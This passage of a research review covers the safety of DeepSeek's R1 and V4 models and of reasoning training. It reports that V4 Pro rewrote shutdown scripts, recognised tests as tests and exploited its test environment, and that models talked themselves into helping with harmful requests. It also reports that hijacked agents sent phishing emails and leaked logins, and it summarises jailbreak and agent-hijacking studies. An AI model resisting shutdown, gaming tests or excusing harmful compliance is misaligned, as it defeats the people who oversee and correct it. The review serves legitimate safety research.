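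People who download R1 get its weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. The filter is separate software on DeepSeek's servers, so the download does not include it. DeepSeek advises developers who offer R1 as a service to build a similar filter. It published the review prompt but only describes the keyword list. A developer who followed this advice exactly would also have to run V3, a second model as large as R1. Someone who wants to use R1 for a harmful purpose has no reason to add a filter.

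Claude, o1 and GPT-4o were tested with whatever filters their developers use, so R1 with its filter is the fair comparison for someone choosing between online services. R1's unfiltered figures are the relevant ones for someone worried about misuse of the downloaded model.

### Harmful content in the trace

DeepSeek also reported scores on six public benchmarks. With the filter, R1 averaged 95.0, compared with 94.6 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 96.3 for V3. Without the filter, R1 averaged about 86. Only the HarmBench score differs between R1's two averages, so the lower one does not fully measure the model's safety without the filter.

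HarmBench is a collection of harmful requests, and a higher score means safer responses.

| Model | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96.0 | 67.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, trace hidden | 96.3 | 58.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, trace shown | 89.3 | 35.0 |

DeepSeek attributes R1's low score to its poor performance on questions about intellectual property, such as requests for the lyrics of a well-known song. Copyright questions make up a quarter of HarmBench's standard text prompts, so if DeepSeek used that mix, they could account for at most 25 of the 65 points that R1 lost.

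Hiding the trace reduced R1's deficit against V3 from 32 points to 9, so most of the difference on this benchmark came from what R1 wrote before its answer. V3 writes no trace, which leaves a judge less text in which to find something harmful. DeepSeek does not say whether it included R1's traces in the responses that GPT-4o labelled for the 1,120 questions. If it did, the same effect could explain some of R1's higher unsafe rate on those questions.

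Unsafe content in R1's trace can do harm even when the final answer is safe, because R1 shows the trace to the user. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, found traces less safe than final answers on every benchmark where they compared the two. R1 sometimes worked through useful details of a harmful request before refusing it. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeChain*, measured how often R1 and its six distilled versions gave a safe answer after an unsafe trace. On one set of harmful requests, 22.4 per cent of responses did so, and these made up more than a third of all safe answers. R1's safety reward evidently did not prevent this, although it covered the trace as well as the answer.

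### Outside tests of R1

The first widely reported outside test of R1 came within two weeks of its release. Researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania gave the model 50 jailbreak prompts and received a harmful response to every one (Fortune, 2025). R1 did better in *SafeChain*'s tests, responding safely to 84.7 per cent of plain harmful requests and 62.8 per cent of 250 jailbreak prompts.

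R1 failed on 37 per cent of jailbreaks in Jiang and colleagues' test, 74 per cent in Zhou and colleagues', 86 per cent in DeepSeek's and 100 per cent in Cisco's. The tests used different prompts and judges, so no single figure describes R1's resistance to jailbreaks. Jiang and colleagues used Llama-Guard, a model built to detect harmful text, which agreed with human labels 88 per cent of the time. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o, and on several of their tests they counted a response as safe only if nothing in it helped with the request.

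Comparisons of R1 with V3 vary just as much between studies. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found some evidence that R1 is substantially less safe than V3, which agrees with DeepSeek's tests. Zhou and colleagues found that which model is safer depends on the task. The *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) compared later versions of both models, V3-0324 and R1-0528, and found R1 no less safe. The table shows the percentage of unsafe responses or successful attacks.

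| Test | Source | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,120 harmful questions | DeepSeek | 17.6 | 25.2 |
| The same questions with jailbreaks | DeepSeek | 36.4 | 85.9 |
| Requests that break laws or company policies | Zhou and colleagues | 61.2 | 48.4 |
| Requests for help with cyberattacks | Zhou and colleagues | 85.4 | 92.6 |
| Misuse of a tool that runs code | Zhou and colleagues | 17.8 | 50.4 |
| Jailbreaks | Zhou and colleagues | 84.6 | 73.9 |
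| Planted instructions that contradict the model's own | Zhou and colleagues | 34.3 | 40.2 |
| Harmful requests, later versions | *FlagEval Findings Report* | 30.8 | 30.0 |
| Jailbreaks, later versions | *FlagEval Findings Report* | 66.7 | 39.6 |

R1 was clearly weaker on tasks involving computer security, especially when the model could run code. It was stronger on the broadest set of requests (5,694 prompts) and on two of the three jailbreak tests. On the third, DeepSeek's, it was weaker, and the difference was by far the largest in either direction on any test. Zhou and colleagues saw R1 sometimes notice a danger while reasoning and then give a relatively safe answer, which may explain some of its successes. In other cases it noticed the danger but continued anyway.

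A model that fails safety tests less often can still be more useful to someone with bad intentions if its unsafe answers are more helpful. Zhou and colleagues took requests that both R1 and V3 had answered unsafely and used two reward models to rate how helpful the answers were. R1's answers scored higher, and they tended to be more detailed and better organised. In simulated attempts to deceive a victim, another model rated R1's skill at 2.89 out of 5 and V3's at 2.17.

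### The US government's evaluation

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, R1-0528 was the most secure of the DeepSeek models, but it still responded to 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

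CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker's instructions divert an agent from its user's task. Agents built on R1-0528 followed such instructions 12 times as often as agents built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.

Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights instead of using the company's service. The results therefore apply to the models without DeepSeek's filter, which had cut R1's failure rate under jailbreaks to 4.3 per cent in the company's tests. This is the right way to assess the models people download, but it overstates the risk from the official service.

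The evaluation also had a political purpose. It responded to a presidential plan that directed CAISI to assess Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary presented it as proof that "American AI dominates". The jailbreak result is still credible, because DeepSeek's own figure for unfiltered R1 is nearly as high. But the success rate depends on which jailbreaks are used. The *FlagEval Findings Report* tested the same R1-0528 with a different set, which succeeded only 39.6 per cent of the time.

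### DeepSeek-V4 and other open models in 2026

CAISI (2026) published its first evaluation of DeepSeek-V4 Pro in May. The evaluation covered only capability and cost, and placed V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) addressed safeguards, comparing GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, with V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6.

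GLM-5.2 did better than the other Chinese models. No publicly available hijacking attack succeeded against it, and it refused most of 30 malicious requests about cyberattacks, even with jailbreaks. But it refused none of CAISI's ten agent tasks that involved building software exploits without an openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones. As before, CAISI tested the Chinese models without extra filters and the American ones with their developers' protections on.

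CAISI treats these results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the models. Anyone who runs open weights can alter them to remove refusals, so resistance to jailbreaks protects mainly against users who cannot or will not do that. R1's scores without filtering have the same limitation.

The most detailed safety test of V4 is Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, published in November 2026. DeepSeek commissioned it, but Concordia designed and ran the tests, agreed its fee in advance and gave DeepSeek no power to change the findings. Concordia tested the August version of V4 Pro with and without guardrails (protections added around the model) and compared it with the April version and with models from Z.ai, Moonshot and OpenAI.

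Safety had improved substantially since April, but the model broke safety rules much more often without guardrails than with them. Jailbreaks that adapted to the model's responses lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the kind of risk. Guardrails recovered between 18.2 and 47.3 points, with the largest gain on biological risks. As with R1 in 2025, the service depends heavily on protections that do not come with the weights, but V4 is more capable than R1. Concordia AI found that V4 can help users find and exploit software vulnerabilities, although it could not complete an attack on a live target by itself.

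Some newer tests concern what an agent does on its own initiative. Without guardrails, V4 Pro rewrote scripts meant to shut it down in 40 per cent of relevant cases, compared with 12 per cent with guardrails. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) had reported similar findings in October from a Chinese AI-safety group, which said DeepSeek's latest model could disable shutdown software, exploit gaps in monitoring and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks.

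The shutdown figures may not reflect how the model behaves in real use, because Concordia AI found that it often recognised the shutdown test as a test. Concordia AI also saw some tendency to search for answers or exploit the test environment instead of solving problems normally. DeepSeek's engineers had seen similar behaviour among agents in training.

### What the training method can explain

Comparing R1 with V3 cannot show whether using few demonstrations caused R1's weak refusals, because the two models also differ in their fine-tuning examples and safety training. Without the full training data, nobody outside DeepSeek can compare how many refusals each model was trained on. People often attribute R1's weak refusals to reasoning training, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* says that its results raise questions about such training.

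Too little safety training is a plausible alternative explanation. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* calls R1's vulnerability unsurprising because the model had no extensive safety training. DeepSeek later disclosed a reward model trained on 106,000 labelled prompts, so the safety training was not negligible, but it evidently was not enough. Other reasoning models did far better on the same tests, so training a model to reason does not inevitably leave it with weak refusals. The *FlagEval* jailbreaks succeeded against Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus 2.1 per cent of the time, and Alibaba's QwQ responded safely to 97.1 per cent of the plain harmful requests in *SafeChain*.

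The trace itself does not seem to be the cause either. DeepSeek-V3.1 can answer with or without a trace using the same weights, and the *FlagEval* jailbreaks succeeded against it 25.0 per cent of the time with reasoning on and 34.4 per cent with it off. Jiang and colleagues found that the R1 models were safest when forced to skip the trace, but were also safer than usual when forced to reason for longer. Longer reasoning therefore has no simple effect on safety, which depends more on what the model does with the extra text.

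R1-Zero would be a better test of training without demonstrations, but DeepSeek's safety tables omit it, and neither CAISI, *SafeChain* nor *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* tested it. A high rate of unsafe answers from R1-Zero would not by itself show that reinforcement learning made the model less safe, because its base model, V3-Base, had no safety training either. Evaluators would need to give the same harmful requests to both models, which differ only in the reinforcement learning, and compare their rates of unsafe answers.

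## Whether reasoning training weakens refusals: controlled comparisons

Two papers from late 2025 compare smaller models before and after reasoning training, and they seem to disagree about whether reinforcement learning alone makes models less safe. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, report that reinforcement learning on mathematics or code leaves a model about as safe as before. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, report that models which had refused nearly every harmful request complied with most of them after reasoning training on harmless material. Both papers found that SFT on reasoning traces makes models less safe.

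### Harmful answers before and after training

Cho and colleagues compared six models trained by RLVR, three of them their own, with the models they started from. They did the same for two models fine-tuned on reasoning traces, OpenThinker-32B and s1.1-32B. All the starting models came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family.

Each model received 1,418 harmful prompts from five sets: 1,000 covering a broad range of harms, 178 asking for hate speech, 100 about physical safety, 100 other harmful questions, and 40 on divisive topics such as immigration. One judge model labelled each answer harmful or not, and another scored it from 0 (safe) to 4. On average, the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points after RLVR and rose by nearly 25 points after SFT. The average score fell by 0.02 after RLVR and rose by 0.83 after SFT.

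These averages combine very different cases. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers for each model, counting every prompt equally. REINFORCE++ is an alternative to GRPO. "Instruct" marks models that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

| Starting model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR, mathematics | 26.0 | 28.6 |
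| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics | 59.8 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR with REINFORCE++, mathematics | 59.8 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, code | 14.5 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 14.5 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 9.8 | 13.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.8 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.8 | 44.1 |

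The average fell only because of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gave harmful answers to most of the prompts before training. That model's improvement is doubtful. On the largest set of prompts, REINFORCE++ cut the share of answers that one judge rated harmful from 62.6 to 38.0 per cent, but the other judge's score fell only from 2.90 to 2.76. The first judge does not count vague or very short answers as harmful, so the model may have become less informative without becoming more cautious.

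The three Instruct models are the proper test of whether RLVR weakens refusals, and all three became slightly worse at refusing. The 32-billion-parameter model's rate of harmful answers on the largest set rose from 9.9 to 15.7 per cent, more than chance would explain. Cho and colleagues tested for an increase across all six RLVR models together, so the large falls in Qwen2.5-Math-7B masked these rises. However, SFT on reasoning traces weakened the same 32-billion-parameter model's refusals about four to nine times as much as RLVR did.

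Part of that difference may arise because the RLVR models learned little, and so had little opportunity to lose their refusals. With RLVR, the 32-billion-parameter model went from 81.6 to 82.2 per cent on MATH-500 and solved one more AIME problem out of 30. Fine-tuning it on s1.1's traces instead raised its MATH-500 score to 91.6 per cent and let it solve 12 more AIME problems. Qwen2.5-7B provides better evidence that RLVR can teach mathematics without much effect on safety. It gained nearly 14 percentage points on MATH-500 while its rate of harmful answers rose by less than 3 percentage points, but it is a base model and so had no refusal training to lose.

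### A theorem about safety drift

Cho and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect little change. They treat a response as following one of several paths, each with a fixed chance g of earning the reward and a fixed chance s of being safe. Training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. The best possible solution multiplies each path's original probability by a weight

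w = exp(g / β)

and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. The average safety after training is therefore the average of s × w under the starting model, divided by the average of w. Since the average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance,

change in safety = Cov(s, w) / average of w

Safety changes only if the paths that earn rewards are safer, or less safe, than the others. (The theorem states this as an upper bound on the size of the change, but its proof shows that the two sides are equal at the best solution.)

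Suppose a model has two equally likely paths and β is 0.5. One path always earns the reward and is safe 60 per cent of the time. The other never earns it and is always safe. Average safety starts at 0.80. The weights are e² ≈ 7.39 and e⁰ = 1, so the rewarded path's probability rises from 50 to about 88 per cent, and safety falls to 0.88 × 0.6 + 0.12 × 1.0 ≈ 0.65. The formula gives the same drop, since the covariance of −0.64 divided by the average weight of 4.19 is about −0.15. If both paths had been safe 80 per cent of the time, the covariance would be zero and safety would stay at 0.80 however much the probabilities changed.

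For cases where reward and safety are related, the paper adds a worst-case limit based on how far the probabilities move. In this example, the limit allows a change of up to 0.76, so it rules out very little.

The theorem gives less protection in practice than it seems to. Cho and colleagues set β at 0.0001 for their 7-billion-parameter models and 0.001 for the larger one. At 0.001, the rewarded path in the example would get a weight of e¹⁰⁰⁰ and take essentially all the probability, which would lower safety to 0.60. A KL penalty this weak would barely restrain a model that reached the best solution. Their models stayed close to where they started at least partly because the researchers stopped training early.

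A more basic problem is that the theorem treats each prompt separately. A mathematics verifier has no answer key for a request to build a weapon, so every response to that request earns the same reward and the formula predicts no change. But a model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so training on one kind can change its behaviour on another. The theorem omits this effect, which seems to be how SFT on mathematics traces raised the share of harmful answers several times over, even though that training also included no harmful requests.

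Even a perfect guarantee of this kind would do little to make zero RL safe, because the base model whose behaviour it preserves has not been trained to refuse. If reinforcement learning changed nothing about safety, R1-Zero would answer harmful requests as readily as V3-Base. A developer who skips supervised examples therefore has to teach refusal separately. DeepSeek did so for R1, but the model still gave unsafe answers to 86 per cent of jailbreak attempts in the company's own test.

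### Models that talk themselves into complying

Yong and Bach gave 313 plainly harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to reasoning models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and to the models they list as their starting points. The starting models gave harmful answers less than 5 per cent of the time. The reasoning models did so 60 to 95 per cent of the time, although their developers had trained them only on subjects such as mathematics, science and code.

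The reasoning models could still identify harmful requests, classifying the same requests as safe or unsafe with 95 to 99 per cent accuracy. Many of their traces described a request as illegal or dangerous and then gave a reason to help anyway. When the request was for a plan to steal customers' credit card details, one model's trace treated the user as a security professional testing a shop's defences. Other traces treated the request as being for a story or a lesson, or suggested that a legal exception might apply. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, because the model generates the kind of excuse that an attacker would otherwise have to write.

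No one had taught the models these excuses directly. The researchers found none of the common phrases, such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical", in the 1,000 examples used to train s1.1. The models also didn't have to learn to cheat at a task first, unlike those in the experiments where reward hacking led to wider misbehaviour.

The researchers tested whether the excuses cause compliance or merely accompany it by examining the activations of s1.1-7B, the numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes. They identified one direction in the activations that tracks compliance and another that tracks how harmful the model perceives a request to be. In 102 traces, a self-jailbreaking sentence raised the compliance measure by 3.1 on average and lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9. When they kept the trace up to that point and had the model write a different sentence without an excuse,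 the two measures barely changed (−0.2 and 0.1). Pushing the activations back towards perceived harmfulness after an excuse made the model refuse more often.

This is good evidence that the excuses matter in that model, but they are not the whole explanation, since only about 20 to 60 per cent of successful cases had one in the trace. Training had apparently also made the model more willing to help before it began reasoning, since the compliance measure was already high when s1.1-7B finished reading a request but strongly negative in the Qwen model it was trained from.

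Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer independent support in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. They fine-tuned base models on 20,480 mathematics problems with either full reasoning traces or only the written solutions. Safety fell much more in the models trained on traces. Both versions covered the same mathematics, so learning to reason at length did more harm than the subject matter. The models trained on traces also excused harmful requests as educational.

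Results are less consistent when comparing a model's answers with and without a trace. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) found that Qwen3-8B was less safe with its thinking mode on. Its safety score on deceptive requests, for example, was 0.71 with thinking and 0.90 without. In the *FlagEval* jailbreak tests, however, DeepSeek-V3.1 was safer with thinking on.

### Why the two papers disagree

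#### Starting models

Yong and Bach describe two of their models as trained only by reinforcement learning, but their evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning alone is weak. One of the two, NVIDIA's Nemotron, was trained with ProRL from a model already fine-tuned on R1's traces. They compare Nemotron with the earlier, non-reasoning Qwen model, as they acknowledge in an appendix footnote, so the measured change includes the effect of that fine-tuning.

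The other is UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL, which Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They trained it by reinforcement learning alone, but from Qwen3-14B-Base. Yong and Bach list the starting model only as "Qwen3". A base model would be unlikely to refuse more than 95 per cent of harmful requests, so they may have compared UniReason with Alibaba's finished Qwen3. If so, they measured the effect of refusal training that UniReason never had. Neither case shows reinforcement learning removing refusals from a model that had them.

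#### Training length and the KL penalty

ProRL trained for thousands of steps, whereas Cho and colleagues stopped early and their models improved little in mathematics. Their runs were too short to rule out that longer training does more damage. The KL penalty probably explains less of the disagreement than training length does, because Cho and colleagues used such a small one. Their 32-billion-parameter model had a penalty ten times as strong as their 7-billion-parameter model's and still lost slightly more safety. Some later recipes drop the penalty altogether, including the one in *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to make models safer.

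#### Judges

The two papers also count harm differently. Yong and Bach had GPT-5 score answers from 1 to 5 and counted anything above 1 as harmful. A score of 2 can mean general but vague guidance, which the judge in the other study was told to ignore. Both papers tested s1.1-32B, which gave harmful answers at least 60 per cent of the time in Yong and Bach's tests and 44 per cent in the other study. The requests and prompt formats also differed, so Yong and Bach's lower threshold may account for only some of that gap. The threshold cannot explain why harmful answers rose after training, because the same judge scored fewer than 5 per cent of the starting models' answers as harmful.

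#### What other comparisons add

Huan and colleagues compared SFT and reinforcement learning on the same mathematics questions and the same base model. Reinforcement learning raised the AIME 2024 score from 13.0 to 55.7 per cent and left the instruction-following score at about 70. SFT on a stronger model's traces raised the AIME score to 52.0 but cut the instruction-following score to 42.3. SFT also moved the token probabilities further from the original model's. These results suggest that reinforcement learning can greatly improve mathematical performance while disturbing other behaviour less than SFT does, although the study did not measure refusals.

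Some of SFT's damage there may have been temporary. Ren and colleagues found that instruction following often dipped early in fine-tuning and recovered with longer training. In their experiments, reasoning and general abilities eventually improved but safety got worse, so longer training alone would not restore safety.

A broader audit, *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), compared reasoning models with matching instruction-tuned models and found harm from both GRPO-style training and SFT. With a neutral system prompt, average toxicity was 18 per cent for the instruction-tuned models, 31 per cent after GRPO-style training and 42 per cent after SFT. GRPO produced the largest increase in stereotyped answers, especially when a prompt encouraged bias without naming a group. These figures average over several models and measure offensive text rather than help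 with dangerous requests, but they suggest that a method that weakens refusals less may do more damage elsewhere.

The evidence favours Cho and colleagues' claim that reinforcement learning on checkable problems weakens refusals less than SFT on reasoning traces does. It does not support their stronger conclusion that RLVR avoids the trade-off altogether. A better test would be to start with copies of one model with good refusals, train one copy by each method to the same high mathematics score, and then have both judges assess the copies' responses to the same requests.

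### Fifty safety examples

If ordinary reasoning training weakens refusals, the easiest remedy is to include some examples of refusing. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B from the original Qwen model, adding 50 examples from STAR-1 to its 1,000 reasoning examples. Each STAR-1 example has a harmful request and a reasoning trace that states the kind of harm, the relevant usage policy and why the model should refuse. The share of harmful answers fell from 80.2 to 4.9 per cent, with no loss on MATH-500 or GPQA Diamond.

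The fix was less complete for a Llama model and under jailbreaks. After the same retraining, the Llama model still gave harmful answers 8.1 per cent of the time. Under jailbreaks, the retrained Qwen model failed on about 14 to 20 per cent of requests, compared with 85 to 92 per cent for the original s1.1-7B. Using all 1,000 STAR-1 examples only reduced Llama's failures on one jailbreak set from 24.6 to 21.4 per cent, so more examples of plain refusals helped little against disguised requests.

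The retrained model still generated excuses for complying, and about 37 per cent of its safe answers followed a trace that contained one. This fits the finding about compliance, since training had reduced the model's initial tendency to help and an excuse was no longer enough to make it comply.

People can check fifty examples by hand, but a model usually writes the traces. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the traces for STAR-1, guided by policies that AI companies had published. *ThinkSafe* (2026) has each model write its own refusal traces. With the same set of prompts, its models gave harmful answers 4.5 per cent of the time on average, compared with 11.5 per cent for a method that begins the trace with a reminder to think about safety.

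The main danger of training on refusals is that a model learns to refuse too much. Developers test for this with harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Yong and Bach tested the retrained model on harmful requests, mathematics and science, but not on questions of this kind.

### Reinforcement learning for safety

Reinforcement learning can also train refusals directly, with a safety judge in place of the mathematics verifier. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model this way on only harmful prompts. The reward soon reached its maximum and the answers became very short. The model had learned to refuse everything, including harmless requests, because refusing is always safe and the reward did not discourage it.

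To solve this, they mixed in harmless prompts, some of which sounded harmful, and rewarded helpful answers to them. They tried mixtures with 10 to 90 per cent harmful prompts. A larger share of harmful prompts made the model safer and also made it refuse more often. At a given level of safety, models that reasoned before answering and were trained by reinforcement learning refused fewer harmless requests than models fine-tuned on traces for the same prompts. So reasoning need not weaken refusals if the reward also measures safety. The method still began with supervised training on about 3,600 responses that DeepSeek-R1 had written to 1,000 harmful prompts.

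*Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to recover after its reasoning turns unsafe. A guard model, trained to detect harmful text, checks each reasoning trace as it is written. When the guard flags the reasoning as unsafe, the method saves the trace up to that point. In later training, the model continues from the saved trace and earns a reward if it recovers and gives a safe answer. For harmless prompts, it earns the reward only if its answer is safe and not a refusal.

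The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek distilled from R1. All figures are percentages, and higher is better. DAPO is a variant of GRPO, and RECAP trains a model to recover from prewritten unsafe openings.

| Safety training | Safe on plain harmful requests | Safe on jailbreaks | Answered harmless look-alikes | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 48.1 | 91.2 | 51.9 |
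| SFT on STAR-1 | 98.1 | 75.0 | 73.6 | 49.0 |
| DAPO | 95.6 | 70.5 | 95.2 | 50.2 |
| RECAP | 95.8 | 74.9 | 94.0 | 52.1 |
| *Self-ReSET* | 97.5 | 91.3 | 96.4 | 52.9 |

SFT made the model safest on plain harmful requests, but the model then refused about a quarter of harmless ones. The reinforcement learning methods were nearly as safe without these extra refusals, probably because their reward penalised them. Learning from the model's own mistakes helped mainly against jailbreaks. When the researchers inserted reasoning that drifted gradually towards harm, *Self-ReSET* recovered in only 23.5 per cent of cases, but the other methods recovered in at most 3 per cent.

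Studies disagree about whether safety training by SFT reduces reasoning ability. Zhang and colleagues report that training on STAR-1 lowered Qwen3-8B's AIME 2024 score from 60.0 to 46.0 per cent, while Jia and colleagues found no loss from the same data on the same model (74.2 before and 74.7 after). The result evidently depends heavily on training and test settings. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found a loss in another Qwen-based model and reduced it by refining the safety examples before training.

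Jia and colleagues also used STAR-1's prompts for reinforcement learning. The distilled 7-billion-parameter model's score on AIR-Bench, a safety test based on regulations and company policies, rose from 0.26 to 0.66, compared with 0.59 for SFT. But AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score, and the paper reports no test on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *SAVeR²* (2026) uses separate rewards for such prompts, including one for reasoning that correctly identifies the request as harmless.

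These methods need few human-written refusals, but they rely on other models to rate harmfulness and helpfulness. Kim and colleagues used OpenAI's moderation service for harmful prompts and a reward model for harmless ones, and *Internalizing Safety Understanding* takes its safety and refusal signals from Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. If the guard model misses a kind of harm, unsafe answers of that kind earn the full reward.
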